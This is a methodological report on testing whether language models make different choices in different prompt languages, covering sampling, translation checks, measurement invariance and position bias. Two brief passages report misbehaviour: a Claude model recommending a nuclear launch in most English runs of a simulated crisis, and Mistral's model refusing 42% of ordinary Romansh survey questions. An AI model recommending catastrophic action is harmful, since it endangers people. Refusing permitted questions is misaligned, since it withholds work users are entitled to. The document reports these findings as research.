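# Does a language model choose differently in different languages? How to measure and test it

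## What it means for a model's choices to depend on language

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on large collections of writing in many languages, and people use it to answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, recommend or make choices for them. The major models accept questions in dozens of languages. Researchers can measure whether a model chooses the same way in all of them by giving it the same choice in, for example, English, Malay and Russian.

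Suppose a person can receive 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number later, such as 2,000 in thirteen months. The tokens are an invented currency, used to avoid exchange rates. This is a decision problem, meaning one choice whose options and stakes are the same in every language. A version is the text of the problem in one particular language and wording, and the prompt language is the language of the problem and its instructions. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave problems of this kind to two OpenAI models in 22 languages. GPT-4 chose the later sum 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian. Both models are now long out of date, but the question of whether choices depend on language also applies to their successors.

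When a model's choices depend on language, the people affected cannot see the difference, so they don't complain about it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that one company serves English, Spanish and French speakers through the same product, while each group sees only its own answers. Regulators, benchmark builders and academic auditors work almost entirely in English, and their results may not carry over to other languages. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models a political questionnaire, between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed in Spanish or French relative to English, though some reversals involved models with similar scores. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few significant differences across five Western European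 languages, so the problem may not be universal. Where it does occur, the stakes can be high. In one simulated crisis in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model recommended a nuclear launch in 93% of runs when it read and reasoned in English, and in 7% when it did both in Japanese.

### From a prompt to a choice share

A model writes its answer one small unit of text at a time. Engineers call these units tokens, but this report calls them "text units" to distinguish them from the currency. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a raw score for every text unit in a fixed vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one unit at random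 according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the instructions allow only the answers "1" for the sooner sum and "2" for the later one, and ignore the small probability of anything else. With scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of the later sum is

P(later) = exp(z₂/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T)]

T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If the sooner sum has a score of 2 and the later sum a score of 1, the later sum comes up 27% of the time at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5 and 38% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the higher-scoring sum comes up almost every time. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at zero, and software treats "temperature 0" as a special case by taking the highest-scoring unit.

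Temperature 0 is a poor setting for comparing languages because it shows only which answer is most probable, not how probable it is. If the later sum has a probability of 51% in Malay and 49% in Russian, the model always chooses the later sum in Malay and the sooner one in Russian, although the difference is trivial. If the probabilities are 10% and 45%, it always chooses the sooner sum in both languages, which hides a large difference. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how commercial services can answer the same prompt differently at that setting. Some models don't offer the setting at all. An error message that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows one model accepting only the default value of 1.

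At any ordinary temperature, then, a single answer is a random draw. Suppose a model chooses the later sum with a probability of 30% in both Malay and Russian. If it answers once in each language, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though language has no effect on the choice. The remedy is to take repeated draws, which are several answers to the same version, each in a fresh conversation. Ten draws estimate a share of 30% with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, and a hundred draws reduce that error to about 5. Repeated draws are even more necessary for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because an early random word can change the reasoning and therefore the choice.

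The probability behind the draws may not be a "preference". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the softmax rule is the same formula as the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice, with the score as utility and the temperature as the scale of random noise. The gap between two scores therefore has the mathematical form of a strength of preference, but it only partly behaves like one. In their tests with menus of investments, the models ranked assets consistently and avoided options that were worse in every respect, but an option's score could change when it was moved within the menu or when a clearly inferior third option was added. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise the same doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may be artifacts of how the evaluator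 asked. An experiment measures how a model behaves on a particular version of the task.

Newer models answer more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated the choice fifty times at each amount and found the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of that switching point was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of these three, although the paper's text calls it the most stable of the group. The experiment did not vary the language. But a model that switches so sharply picks the same option nearly every time on most problems, so a difference between languages will show only in problems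 close to the switching point.

### Two problems, three languages

The choice share p(m, l, i) is the fraction of valid answers that pick a given option, here the later sum, when model m receives decision problem i in prompt language l. The language effect is the difference

p(m, l, i) − p(m, r, i)

where r is a reference language, usually English. The model and the problem are the same in both terms. The figures below are invented, with 100 valid answers behind each share. The sooner option is always 1,000 tokens in one month.

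| Later option | English | Malay | Russian | Malay minus English | Russian minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 tokens in 13 months | 20% | 35% | 40% | +15 | +20 |
| 3,000 tokens in 13 months | 70% | 85% | 55% | +15 | −15 |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 47.5% | +15 | +2.5 |

Subtracting within a row is necessary because comparing Malay answers about 3,000 tokens with English answers about 1,050 would give a gap of 65 points, 50 of which come from the different amounts of money.

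We can ask four separate questions about such a table. The simplest is whether one particular language differs from English. Malay does, by 15 points on both problems. A company that has tested its product in English and wants to sell it in Malaysia needs to know about this difference.

Whether languages differ among themselves is a separate question from whether they differ from English. Twenty languages could agree perfectly with one another and all differ from English, or they could vary widely on both sides of English and show no difference from it on average. Real variation among languages, beyond what random draws produce, is called cross-language heterogeneity, and it can be large even in a study that doesn't include English. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers on Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same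 answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral's model did so on 50.0%. Mistral's share of yes answers ranged from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers.

If a model's choices do differ between languages, a researcher may want to know whether some trait of the languages explains the pattern, such as their grammar or their resource level (how much text in each was available for training). For this question, each language counts as one case. The table has only three, so any trait that Malay has and the other two lack would appear to explain its result equally well.

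The hardest question is what exactly has changed. A language could alter the trade-off itself, that is, how much extra money makes up for a given delay. It could add a constant pull towards waiting, whatever the sums and dates. Or it could make the answers noisier, so that they follow the sums less closely. Goli and Singh estimate a choice model that separates the first of these from the last. Rearranged, it reads

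ln[P(later) / P(sooner)] = (1/μ) × [ln(r/1000) − g × ln(1 + δ)]

with r the later sum, g the extra wait in years, δ the yearly discount rate (higher means less patient) and μ the noise parameter, which is large when choices respond weakly to differences in value. In the table g is 1, and two rows are enough to solve for two unknowns. In English the left side rises from −1.39 to 0.85 between the rows while ln(r/1000) rises from 0.05 to 1.10. That makes 1/μ about 2.1 and μ about 0.47, and puts the point of indifference, where both options are equally likely, near 2,010 tokens. The same arithmetic for Malay gives almost the same noise, 0.45, but indifference at about 1,380 tokens. For Russian it gives indifference at about 2,120, close to English, and a noise parameter of 1.73. So the Russian answers imply nearly the English trade-off and follow it far more loosely, which pulls both shares towards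 one half. The average effect of +2.5 points conceals all of this.

The Malay result is still ambiguous. When every problem has the same twelve-month gap, a lower discount rate and a constant pull towards waiting produce the same choices. A problem with a shorter gap would distinguish them. If the later option is 1,059 tokens in two months, the model should choose to wait about 50% of the time in English. In Malay, it should wait about 52% of the time if the language only lowers the discount rate, because a lower rate makes little difference over two months, and about 70% of the time if the language adds a constant pull towards waiting.

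In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-3.5's choices varied by language but did not change with the interest rate on offer, which ranged from 5% to 200% a year, so the language differences cannot have been differences in patience in any usual sense. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for models, accordingly reports both the interest rate that best fits a model's choices between $100 now and more later, and how reliably the choices follow that rate.

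### The same question about people

Psychologists studied whether people choose differently in different languages well before anyone studied this in models. According to *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, this research began with Keysar and colleagues, who found that describing a choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost swayed people less in a foreign language than in their own.

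In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues extended the idea to moral judgment. Participants imagined standing on a footbridge, where pushing a heavy man in front of a train would kill him but save five others. In the first experiment, 317 people were randomly assigned to their native language or a foreign one, and 20% said they would push him in the native language, compared with 33% in the foreign one. In the second, with 725 speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% and 44%.

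Poor comprehension could produce that result without any change in moral judgment, since random answers move the share towards 50%. To check, Costa and colleagues added a milder dilemma in which one diverts the train with a switch. Most people accept doing this, so random answers should have lowered the share who did, but it was 81% in the native language and 80% in the foreign one. They also found that the effect came from using a foreign language, not from the culture associated with a particular language, since English speakers were more willing to push in Spanish and Spanish speakers were more willing in English.

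The cause and size of the effect are less certain. Costa and colleagues attribute it to weaker emotion in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, also found the footbridge effect, but the foreign language weakened emotion in both dilemmas, and this did not explain the difference in judgment. They suggest that a foreign language makes social and moral norms less accessible. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found the effect only in dilemmas with direct physical contact, where it was very small. The 26-point effect in the second experiment therefore does not show how large the effect usually is.

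The claim closest to the choice between 1,000 tokens and a later sum comes from economics. English speakers have to mark a prediction as future ("it will be cold"), while Finnish speakers can use the present tense. *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (Chen, 2013) argued that languages like Finnish, which treat present and future alike, encourage people to provide for the future. It reported that their speakers save more, retire with more wealth and smoke less. Chen suggested that constantly marking the future makes waiting less attractive because the future feels further away or its dates feel more exact.

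Chen later helped to weaken the case. Languages and cultures both inherit features from common ancestors, so neighbouring languages are not independent evidence. When Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015) allowed for this in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, the link between language and saving shrank. It was no longer significant under the strictest tests, though it survived several others. Later findings are mixed. In *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023) asked similar people the same payment questions in different languages and found different time preferences, in the direction Chen predicted. In *Language and economic behaviour*, Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often individuals actually use the future tense, and found that English speakers who use it more discount the future less. They think this is because "will"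 conveys certainty rather than distance. Chen's correlation may be real, but his explanation looks doubtful.

Goli and Singh chose their 22 languages partly to see whether models reproduce Chen's pattern. Testing a model removes one difficulty of the human studies, because the same model can answer in every language. But related languages are still not independent cases. GPT-3.5 gave 138,600 answers in only 22 languages, and three of the ten without an obligatory future tense were Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are closely related.

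## Writing the same problem in several languages

A model always receives a decision problem in a particular wording, so a comparison between Malay and English compares two texts as well as two languages. Suppose a translator renders "1,000 tokens in one month" with a Russian phrase that means "within one month". The earlier payment could then arrive as soon as tomorrow, so a model might choose it more often in Russian even if it is equally patient in both languages. Sampling more answers doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the response to the mistranslated problem.

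A pattern shared by several models can also come from the wording of a translation rather than from the language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The models varied across languages in similar ways, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. But all eleven had read the same translations, which Claude Opus 4.7 had produced once for each language, so the paper reports the effect of language and wording together.

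Wording matters a great deal in their data. About 88% of the variance in the scores was between passages that shared the same model, language and topic. The ten prompts for each such combination differed in genre, phrasing and the aspect of the topic they asked about. Regenerating five models' passages at temperature 0 left the figure almost unchanged, so random sampling was not the cause.

### Units, translators and reviewers

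Sums of money are hard to keep equivalent across languages. A thousand ringgit and a thousand roubles have different values, and converting at the exchange rate doesn't account for local prices. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much compensation models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language raised the amount in all but two cases, sometimes a hundredfold, and the pattern did not clearly follow the cost of living.

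Experimenters avoid currencies by inventing a unit, such as Goli and Singh's tokens or the "ECU" in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), whose prompt explains only that an ECU is a monetary unit. An invented unit still needs a translation. A Russian translator can render "token" as *zheton*, the metal piece that opens a turnstile, or as *token*, which readers may associate with cryptocurrency.

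Economists who ran experiments in several countries had the same difficulty, and one team addressed it by adding a control. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) had people play a bargaining game and a market game. Only the bargaining outcomes differed between the four countries. The team concluded that languages, currencies and experimenters were unlikely to explain this, since they would have affected the market outcomes too. A study of models can also include a problem that a model should answer the same way in every language. But this control tests only the text that the two problems share, so it would miss a mistake that appears only in the bargaining instructions.

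The next safeguard is to make the translator, the back-translator and the reviewer independent of one another, as the University at Buffalo's *Guidelines for Translation and Cultural Equivalency of Instruments* (2017) require. Studies of models also need to keep the translator separate from the models being tested, because a language model that translates the material may introduce its own interpretation. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used the translation services DeepL and Google Translate for this reason. Amayuelas and colleagues used a language model to translate, but excluded its whole family from the audit. A second, independent translation is more useful than further polishing of the first, because it lets researchers measure how much the results depend on the translator.

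In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original puts the translation back into the source language, and the researcher compares the two texts. The method raises many false alarms. When Amayuelas and colleagues checked 1,770 short phrases with two translation systems, only 46% came back word for word with one system and 63% with the other. Many of the rest were correct, such as a Spanish translation of "supporting" that came back as "in favor of".

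Back-translation also misses real errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a moral question in which "Wrong" became the French *Faux*, which means factually false. A back-translator could easily turn *Faux* into "Wrong" again, hiding the error. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. Reviewers who read the 20% of passages that back-translation ranked as riskiest would have found 67% of the major errors. The sample deliberately contained many bad translations.

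Back-translation can also be a weaker check in the languages where researchers need it most. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the back-translated scenarios matched the originals well in almost every language, but shared noticeably fewer words with them in Zulu. Some researchers also use back-translation to choose among candidate translations. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) translated each candidate back four times, took the five candidates closest to the original on average, and kept the one whose back-translations varied least. This rule is repeatable, though it may favour word-for-word translations that match the original when translated back but read oddly to a native speaker.

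Only a bilingual reader can judge tone and ambiguity. For *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two native Chinese speakers with fluent English read a random sample of translated moral dilemmas and confirmed that the translations kept the moral framing. The paper also argues that translation cannot explain its results because different models responded differently to the same texts. That argument is weak, since two models can also respond differently to the same awkward phrase. Its comparison of effect sizes is more persuasive. It estimates that the bias from translation is below 0.025 standard deviations, while the effects under study are above 1.6.

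Reviewers should read the whole prompt, including the stated goal. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses prisoner's dilemma templates whose Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but ask the player to maximise a reward.

Machine translation can still preserve moral content. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) found that classifiers recognised moral themes almost as well in Polish translations as in the English originals. The gap was typically 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But preserving a text's theme is easier than keeping two options exactly as attractive as they were in the original.

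### Sixty-two political statements, translated twice and reworded

Levy Yeyati and colleagues combined several of these safeguards in one experiment. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements. Eighteen statements count towards an economic axis (left to right), 43 towards a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), and one towards neither. They sent each model every statement four times per language, each time in a new conversation at temperature 0.5, and offered four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of 3,720 planned calls, eight failed and one gave an unusable answer, leaving 3,711 answers.

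For model m and languages l and l′, the shift along an axis is

Δ(m, l, l′) = (1/c) × Σ [w(m, l, q) − w(m, l′, q)]

Here w is the number of points that the model's answers to statement q contribute to the axis, averaged over the four runs. The sum covers only statements with valid answers in both languages, so a missing answer can reduce the number of statements compared but cannot create a difference by itself. The constant c, which is 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social axis, converts the sum into the questionnaire's units. The measure follows the same idea as the language effect but uses questionnaire points instead of choice shares.

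Five models, two axes and three pairs of languages give 30 shifts. To see which shifts depended on a few statements, the study repeatedly drew new sets of statements from the questionnaire, with replacement, and recalculated. Thirteen shifts stayed reliably on one side of zero. Three of these compare Spanish with French and follow by subtraction from the comparisons with English, so there are fewer than thirteen separate findings. The shifts had no common direction. Between English and Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 units to the economic right and Mistral Large moved 1.7 units to the left.

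The authors audited all 62 statements for changes of meaning between English and Spanish before looking at any answers. This order matters because a reviewer who knows which statements produced the gap will look harder for faults in those. The audit flagged ten statements (16%), which accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, only slightly more than their share of the questionnaire. Leaving them out did not change the sign of any robust Spanish–English shift.

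A few statements nevertheless accounted for much of the result. The five largest contributors made up 57% of the economic movement and 38% of the social movement, compared with 28% and 12% if all statements had contributed equally. Some of these five differ in substance between the English and the official Spanish, and the audit had caught only some of those differences. A questionnaire's average can therefore depend heavily on how a few sentences were translated.

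The study then replaced the official Spanish and French texts with DeepL translations, which changed 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Separately, it reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows some of the resulting shifts, with positive numbers meaning further right or more authoritarian.

| Shift relative to English | Official | DeepL | Reworded |
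|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic, French | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, economic, Spanish | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2, economic, French | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic, Spanish | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, economic, Spanish | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Mistral Large, social, Spanish | −1.21 | −1.32 | −1.23 |

With the DeepL texts, twelve of the thirteen robust shifts kept their sign and stayed robust, all except Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish. Six other shifts became robust. This is good evidence that the official translations did not create the overall pattern. But both comparisons use the same English answers, so anything odd in the English wording would affect both.

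The results were less stable with the reworded questionnaire, which changed the English text too. Eleven of the thirteen shifts remained, but GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared. Four of the five models were reliably further left on the economic axis in Spanish than in English with the reworded texts, compared with only Mistral Large with the official texts. This is probably because four models' English economic scores were 0.9 to 2.5 units further right with the reworded text, a difference as large as many of the language shifts. The two sets of answers were collected in separate sessions, so the paper does not treat this difference as a pure effect of wording. It still suggests that a study needs several wordings in its reference language as well as in the others.

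The models also answered differently across languages on another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but the differences were not the same. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the economic left in Spanish. Of the three, only Mistral Large had also done so on the official Political Compass.

The reversals in the model rankings, which affect four or five of the ten pairs of models on each axis, need similar care. Three pairs on each axis reverse with both Spanish translations. Three pairs on the economic axis and four on the social axis reverse with both French translations. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 units apart on the social axis in English, so their order means little in any language.

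### What a mistranslation costs

Tests of ability allow a more direct estimate of the damage, because a researcher can count correct answers. Thellmann and colleagues studied English questions on general knowledge, science and arithmetic that DeepL had translated into European languages. Four language models marked translation errors. The analysis covers 651 pairs of a question and a language, and 4,993 answers from eight other models. Its main equation is

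P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, S is 1 if the English original already had a flaw, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English question correctly. The function σ turns any number into a probability. C stands for fixed effects, here a separate intercept for each language, question set and model, so that the effect of a weak model or a difficult language is not mistaken for the effect of a bad translation.

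The model was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, depending on which model was used to mark the errors. For questions it could answer in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Flaws in the English original had a smaller and less certain effect. For 63% of the answers to translated questions, GPT-5.2 found an error in the translation, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

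These estimates are associations and may be too high, because complicated sentences are harder both to translate and to answer, and controlling for success in English only partly corrects for this. Mistakes in marking the errors could instead make the estimates too low. GPT-5.2 agreed best with professional translators about where the errors were, but the agreement was only moderate (0.55 out of 1).

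Removing the estimated effect of the errors left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, unlike on the political questionnaire. The difference makes sense because a mistranslated arithmetic question usually lowers every model's score, while a mistranslated political statement, which has no correct answer, can push one model to the left and another to the right.

### When a question changes in translation

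Careful reading cannot find every problem, and the established guidelines for translated tests call for statistical checks alongside expert judgement, as Sireci, Harter and Ehrlich (2006) explain in *Evaluating guidelines for test adaptations*. The property that these checks look for is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the answer to question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

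where ξ is the trait that the question should measure, λᵢ says how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random noise. Measurement invariance holds if, at any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in every group. For translated questions the groups are languages. If αᵢ is higher in Malay, two models with the same trait will give different answers, and the difference between their averages says nothing about the trait. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the λᵢ to be equal, and does not justify comparing averages.

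*AIPsychoBench* (2025) includes a case where the statements may not mean the same thing in both languages. Models scored 20.2% higher in Arabic than in English on the part of a self-worth scale that concerns God's love. The score alone doesn't show whether the models' "self-worth" depends more on God in Arabic or whether the statements express something more conventional in that language.

A single question that behaves differently in two groups whose members have the same underlying trait shows differential item functioning. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for it in two translated tests that about a hundred models had taken, one of school mathematics in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in seven. Their fullest model of an answer is

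P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the ability of the language model. The other three quantities belong to the question: b is its difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), and c is the chance that even a very weak model gets it right. The authors estimated these separately in each language and compared the rankings, using a measure that is 1 when all languages rank the questions identically and near 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. In mathematics, difficulty reached 0.52, guessing 0.41 and discrimination only 0.18.

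Before testing individual questions, they had to allow for some languages being harder for models overall. They chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They used these to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether any other question had become harder or easier. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions had shifted significantly. In Swahili the figures were 63% and 69%. These rates leave out the anchors, which were chosen for their stability. If none of the 63 mathematics anchors had shifted, the rate for the whole mathematics test would be about 36%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may give different results.

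### Where no answer is correct

Most of this method also works for choices. If we replace "answers correctly" with "chooses the later sum", θ becomes a general inclination to wait, and b measures how unattractive the wait is in a particular problem. The discrimination a corresponds to 1/μ, the inverse of the noise parameter. Surveys of people already use this method to measure attitudes. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) found that two items worked differently in the English form of a bilingual questionnaire. Estimating those two separately for each language left the other results essentially unchanged.

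In an ability test, the analyst subtracts the overall difference between languages before looking for faulty questions. A study of choices can't discard that difference, because it is the result. In the invented Malay figures, the share of choices for the later sum rose from 20% to 35% on one problem and from 70% to 85% on the other. On the formula's logarithmic scale, these increases are 0.77 and 0.89. Because they are so similar, a test for differential item functioning would probably find nothing, which is correct if Malay makes the model more willing to wait. But the test would also find nothing if one badly chosen word in the shared template made the later sum more attractive in every problem.

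The invented Russian figures show the opposite failure. The changes are +0.98 and −0.65, which the test would flag with enough answers, but noisier choices produce exactly this pattern even when neither translation is at fault. The test can find a problem that behaves differently from the others, but it cannot show that the average is correct. That requires evidence from independent translations, bilingual readers and control problems.

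In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) gave ten open models short contexts in English and seven other languages, each with two possible continuations, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it. A score of 0.5 means that a model finds both equally likely. Kumar also reworded the English items, partly as a placebo, since a change under rewording cannot come from the language. The average English score was 0.536, and every model scored lower in every other language than in English. The drop clearly exceeded the change from rewording in Hindi, Korean and Swahili.

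Claude Opus 5.5 then rated 69% of the 2,497 translations as fully preserving the contrast between the two continuations. The flawed translations showed a larger drop, but the drop beyond what rewording causes was almost the same for the faithful translations alone (0.018) as for all of them (0.020), so detectable translation errors explain little of it.

The scores of individual items changed far more than the averages. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation, or 0.27 for faithful translations. Unreliable scores in the other languages do not seem to explain the lower correlation, because translated items in Hindi and Spanish correlated above 0.8 with their own rewordings, although these rewordings stayed close to the text. So a model with a lower average in Hindi may be less inclined to stereotypes, or inclined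 to different ones. Kumar's data cannot show whether the models' associations differ between languages or whether even faithful translations differ slightly in meaning.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance when measuring values. *GYROval* (2026) notes that a well-known index of emancipative values in humans fails the test across countries, and that its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. But the paper also reports a reason to be stricter with models. Across 29 questionnaires, people who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with those worded in the other, while models tended to agree with both. Such response habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A translation that makes "agree" sound slightly more natural could therefore shift a model's score on a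 whole scale.

Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that a human trait such as personality may not exist in a model, in which case no translation could preserve its measurement. This objection applies less to a single choice, such as 1,000 tokens in one month or 3,000 in thirteen months. Comparing how often a model picks each option requires only that the options and stakes be the same in each language, not that the model have a trait. Combining many such choices into a measure of "patience" does require that the trait exist in the model and that translation preserve its measurement.

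## Getting and recording the model's choice

The steps between the prompt and the data file can create a false language effect even when the translation is faithful. In a call in Malay, for example, a program fills the template with the sums and dates, lists the two options as 1 and 2, asks for the number alone, and sends the text in a new conversation. The model replies "2", or perhaps "Jawapan saya ialah 2" ("my answer is 2"). A second program finds the number, looks up which option had that number in this call, and stores "later" as the data point. If the second program accepts only a bare number, and the model writes full sentences more often in Malay than in English, more answers will be missing from the Malay data.

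### Counting answers or reading probabilities

A researcher can estimate how often a model chooses the later sum by repeating the call and counting the answers. Some software also reports the probabilities the model gave to the text units "1" and "2", in which case a single call may be enough.

The proof by Buchanan and Foster explains what these probabilities measure. In a random utility model, which economists use to describe human choices, a person adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the option with the higher total. For a text unit i with score zᵢ, the total is

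Uᵢ = zᵢ + T × εᵢ

where T is the temperature and εᵢ is a shock from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability that a given total is the highest turns out to be exactly the softmax formula. Suppose also that the scores follow the value V of the options, so that zᵢ = κVᵢ + c, with κ a positive scale and c the same for every option in the prompt. Subtracting one score from the other removes c:

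z(later) − z(sooner) = κ × [V(later) − V(sooner)] = T × ln[P(later) / P(sooner)]

Economists have to infer a person's gap in utility between options from many choices, but they can calculate a model's gap from its probabilities. This assumes that the model's scores follow value, which the proof doesn't show. The assumption fails if the gap changes while the options stay the same.

Not every company reveals the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they had to sample each menu 20 to 50 times.

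When a model answers with a single letter, reading its probabilities and sampling its answers repeatedly should give similar results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-unit probabilities of four small models with 100 draws per prompt at temperature 1, and found an average similarity of 0.980, where 1 means identical distributions. The prompts included three solved examples that showed the model how to reply with one letter, which makes agreement more likely. The probabilities can also change between identical requests. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a case where a model was asked twice to grade a piece of research, and the probability of a grade of 3 was 90% in one reply and 82% in the next.

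Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, are more critical of first-unit probabilities. They put political survey questions to ten open models in English or German, obtained answers in eight ways, and checked whether the answers stayed the same when they reversed the options or replaced the option texts with letters. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-unit probabilities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.74 when the software forced the model to output one of the options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer. This doesn't contradict Jian and colleagues, who compared the two methods on the same prompt, because a hundred one-letter answers to a badly arranged prompt reproduce the same bias as the probabilities.

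Models that reason before they answer leave little choice of method. Their probability of choosing the later sum is an average over all the reasoning texts r that they might write:

P(later) = Σ P(r) × P(later | r)

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning text usually settles the answer. The probability of "2" after one such text is therefore close to 0 or 1, which makes it a poor estimate of the average across reasoning texts, so the researcher has to sample new reasoning for every draw. Since most leading models now reason, repeated draws are the safer default for comparing languages. For open-weight models that answer directly, reading the probabilities is an alternative that takes little compute.

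Repeated sampling needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 the model gives its most probable answer almost every time and further calls add little information. *AIPsychoBench* averaged five runs at temperature 0, which are closer to one observation than to five. Extra calls would be more useful for testing other wordings or the reverse order of options.

The most probable answer can also be unrepresentative. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. When Mistral's model reasoned first and always took the most probable text unit, its mean squared distance from average American answers was 0.188, compared with 0.022 with sampling. No two of the countries compared were more than 0.069 apart, so the method of drawing answers mattered more than the difference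 between countries such as Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends drawing dozens of samples.

### Which option comes first

Buchanan and Foster tested for position bias by offering models two identical portfolios. A model without position bias would split its probability evenly between them. Llama 3.1 8B came close, with an average split of about 58 to 42, while Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put nearly all their probability on one label.

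Position also changed the measured value of options that weren't identical. For Qwen 3 14B, being listed first added 1.38 to an option's score. Each percentage point of expected yearly return added 0.63, so being first had the same effect as slightly more than two percentage points of return. Gemma 4 slightly favoured the second position. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on one set of menus and the second on another, so a researcher can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

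The remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting every decision problem equally often in both orders. Suppose a model always picks the first option. It chooses the later sum every time that sum comes first and never when it comes second, so its average share of later choices is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. Without counterbalancing, the same model would appear either perfectly patient or perfectly impatient, depending on the order used. Pooling the answers can distort the share if some are invalid. If the model gives 50 valid answers when the later sum comes first and 40 when it comes second, the pooled share is 50/90, or 56%. The researcher should therefore calculate a share for each order and average the two.

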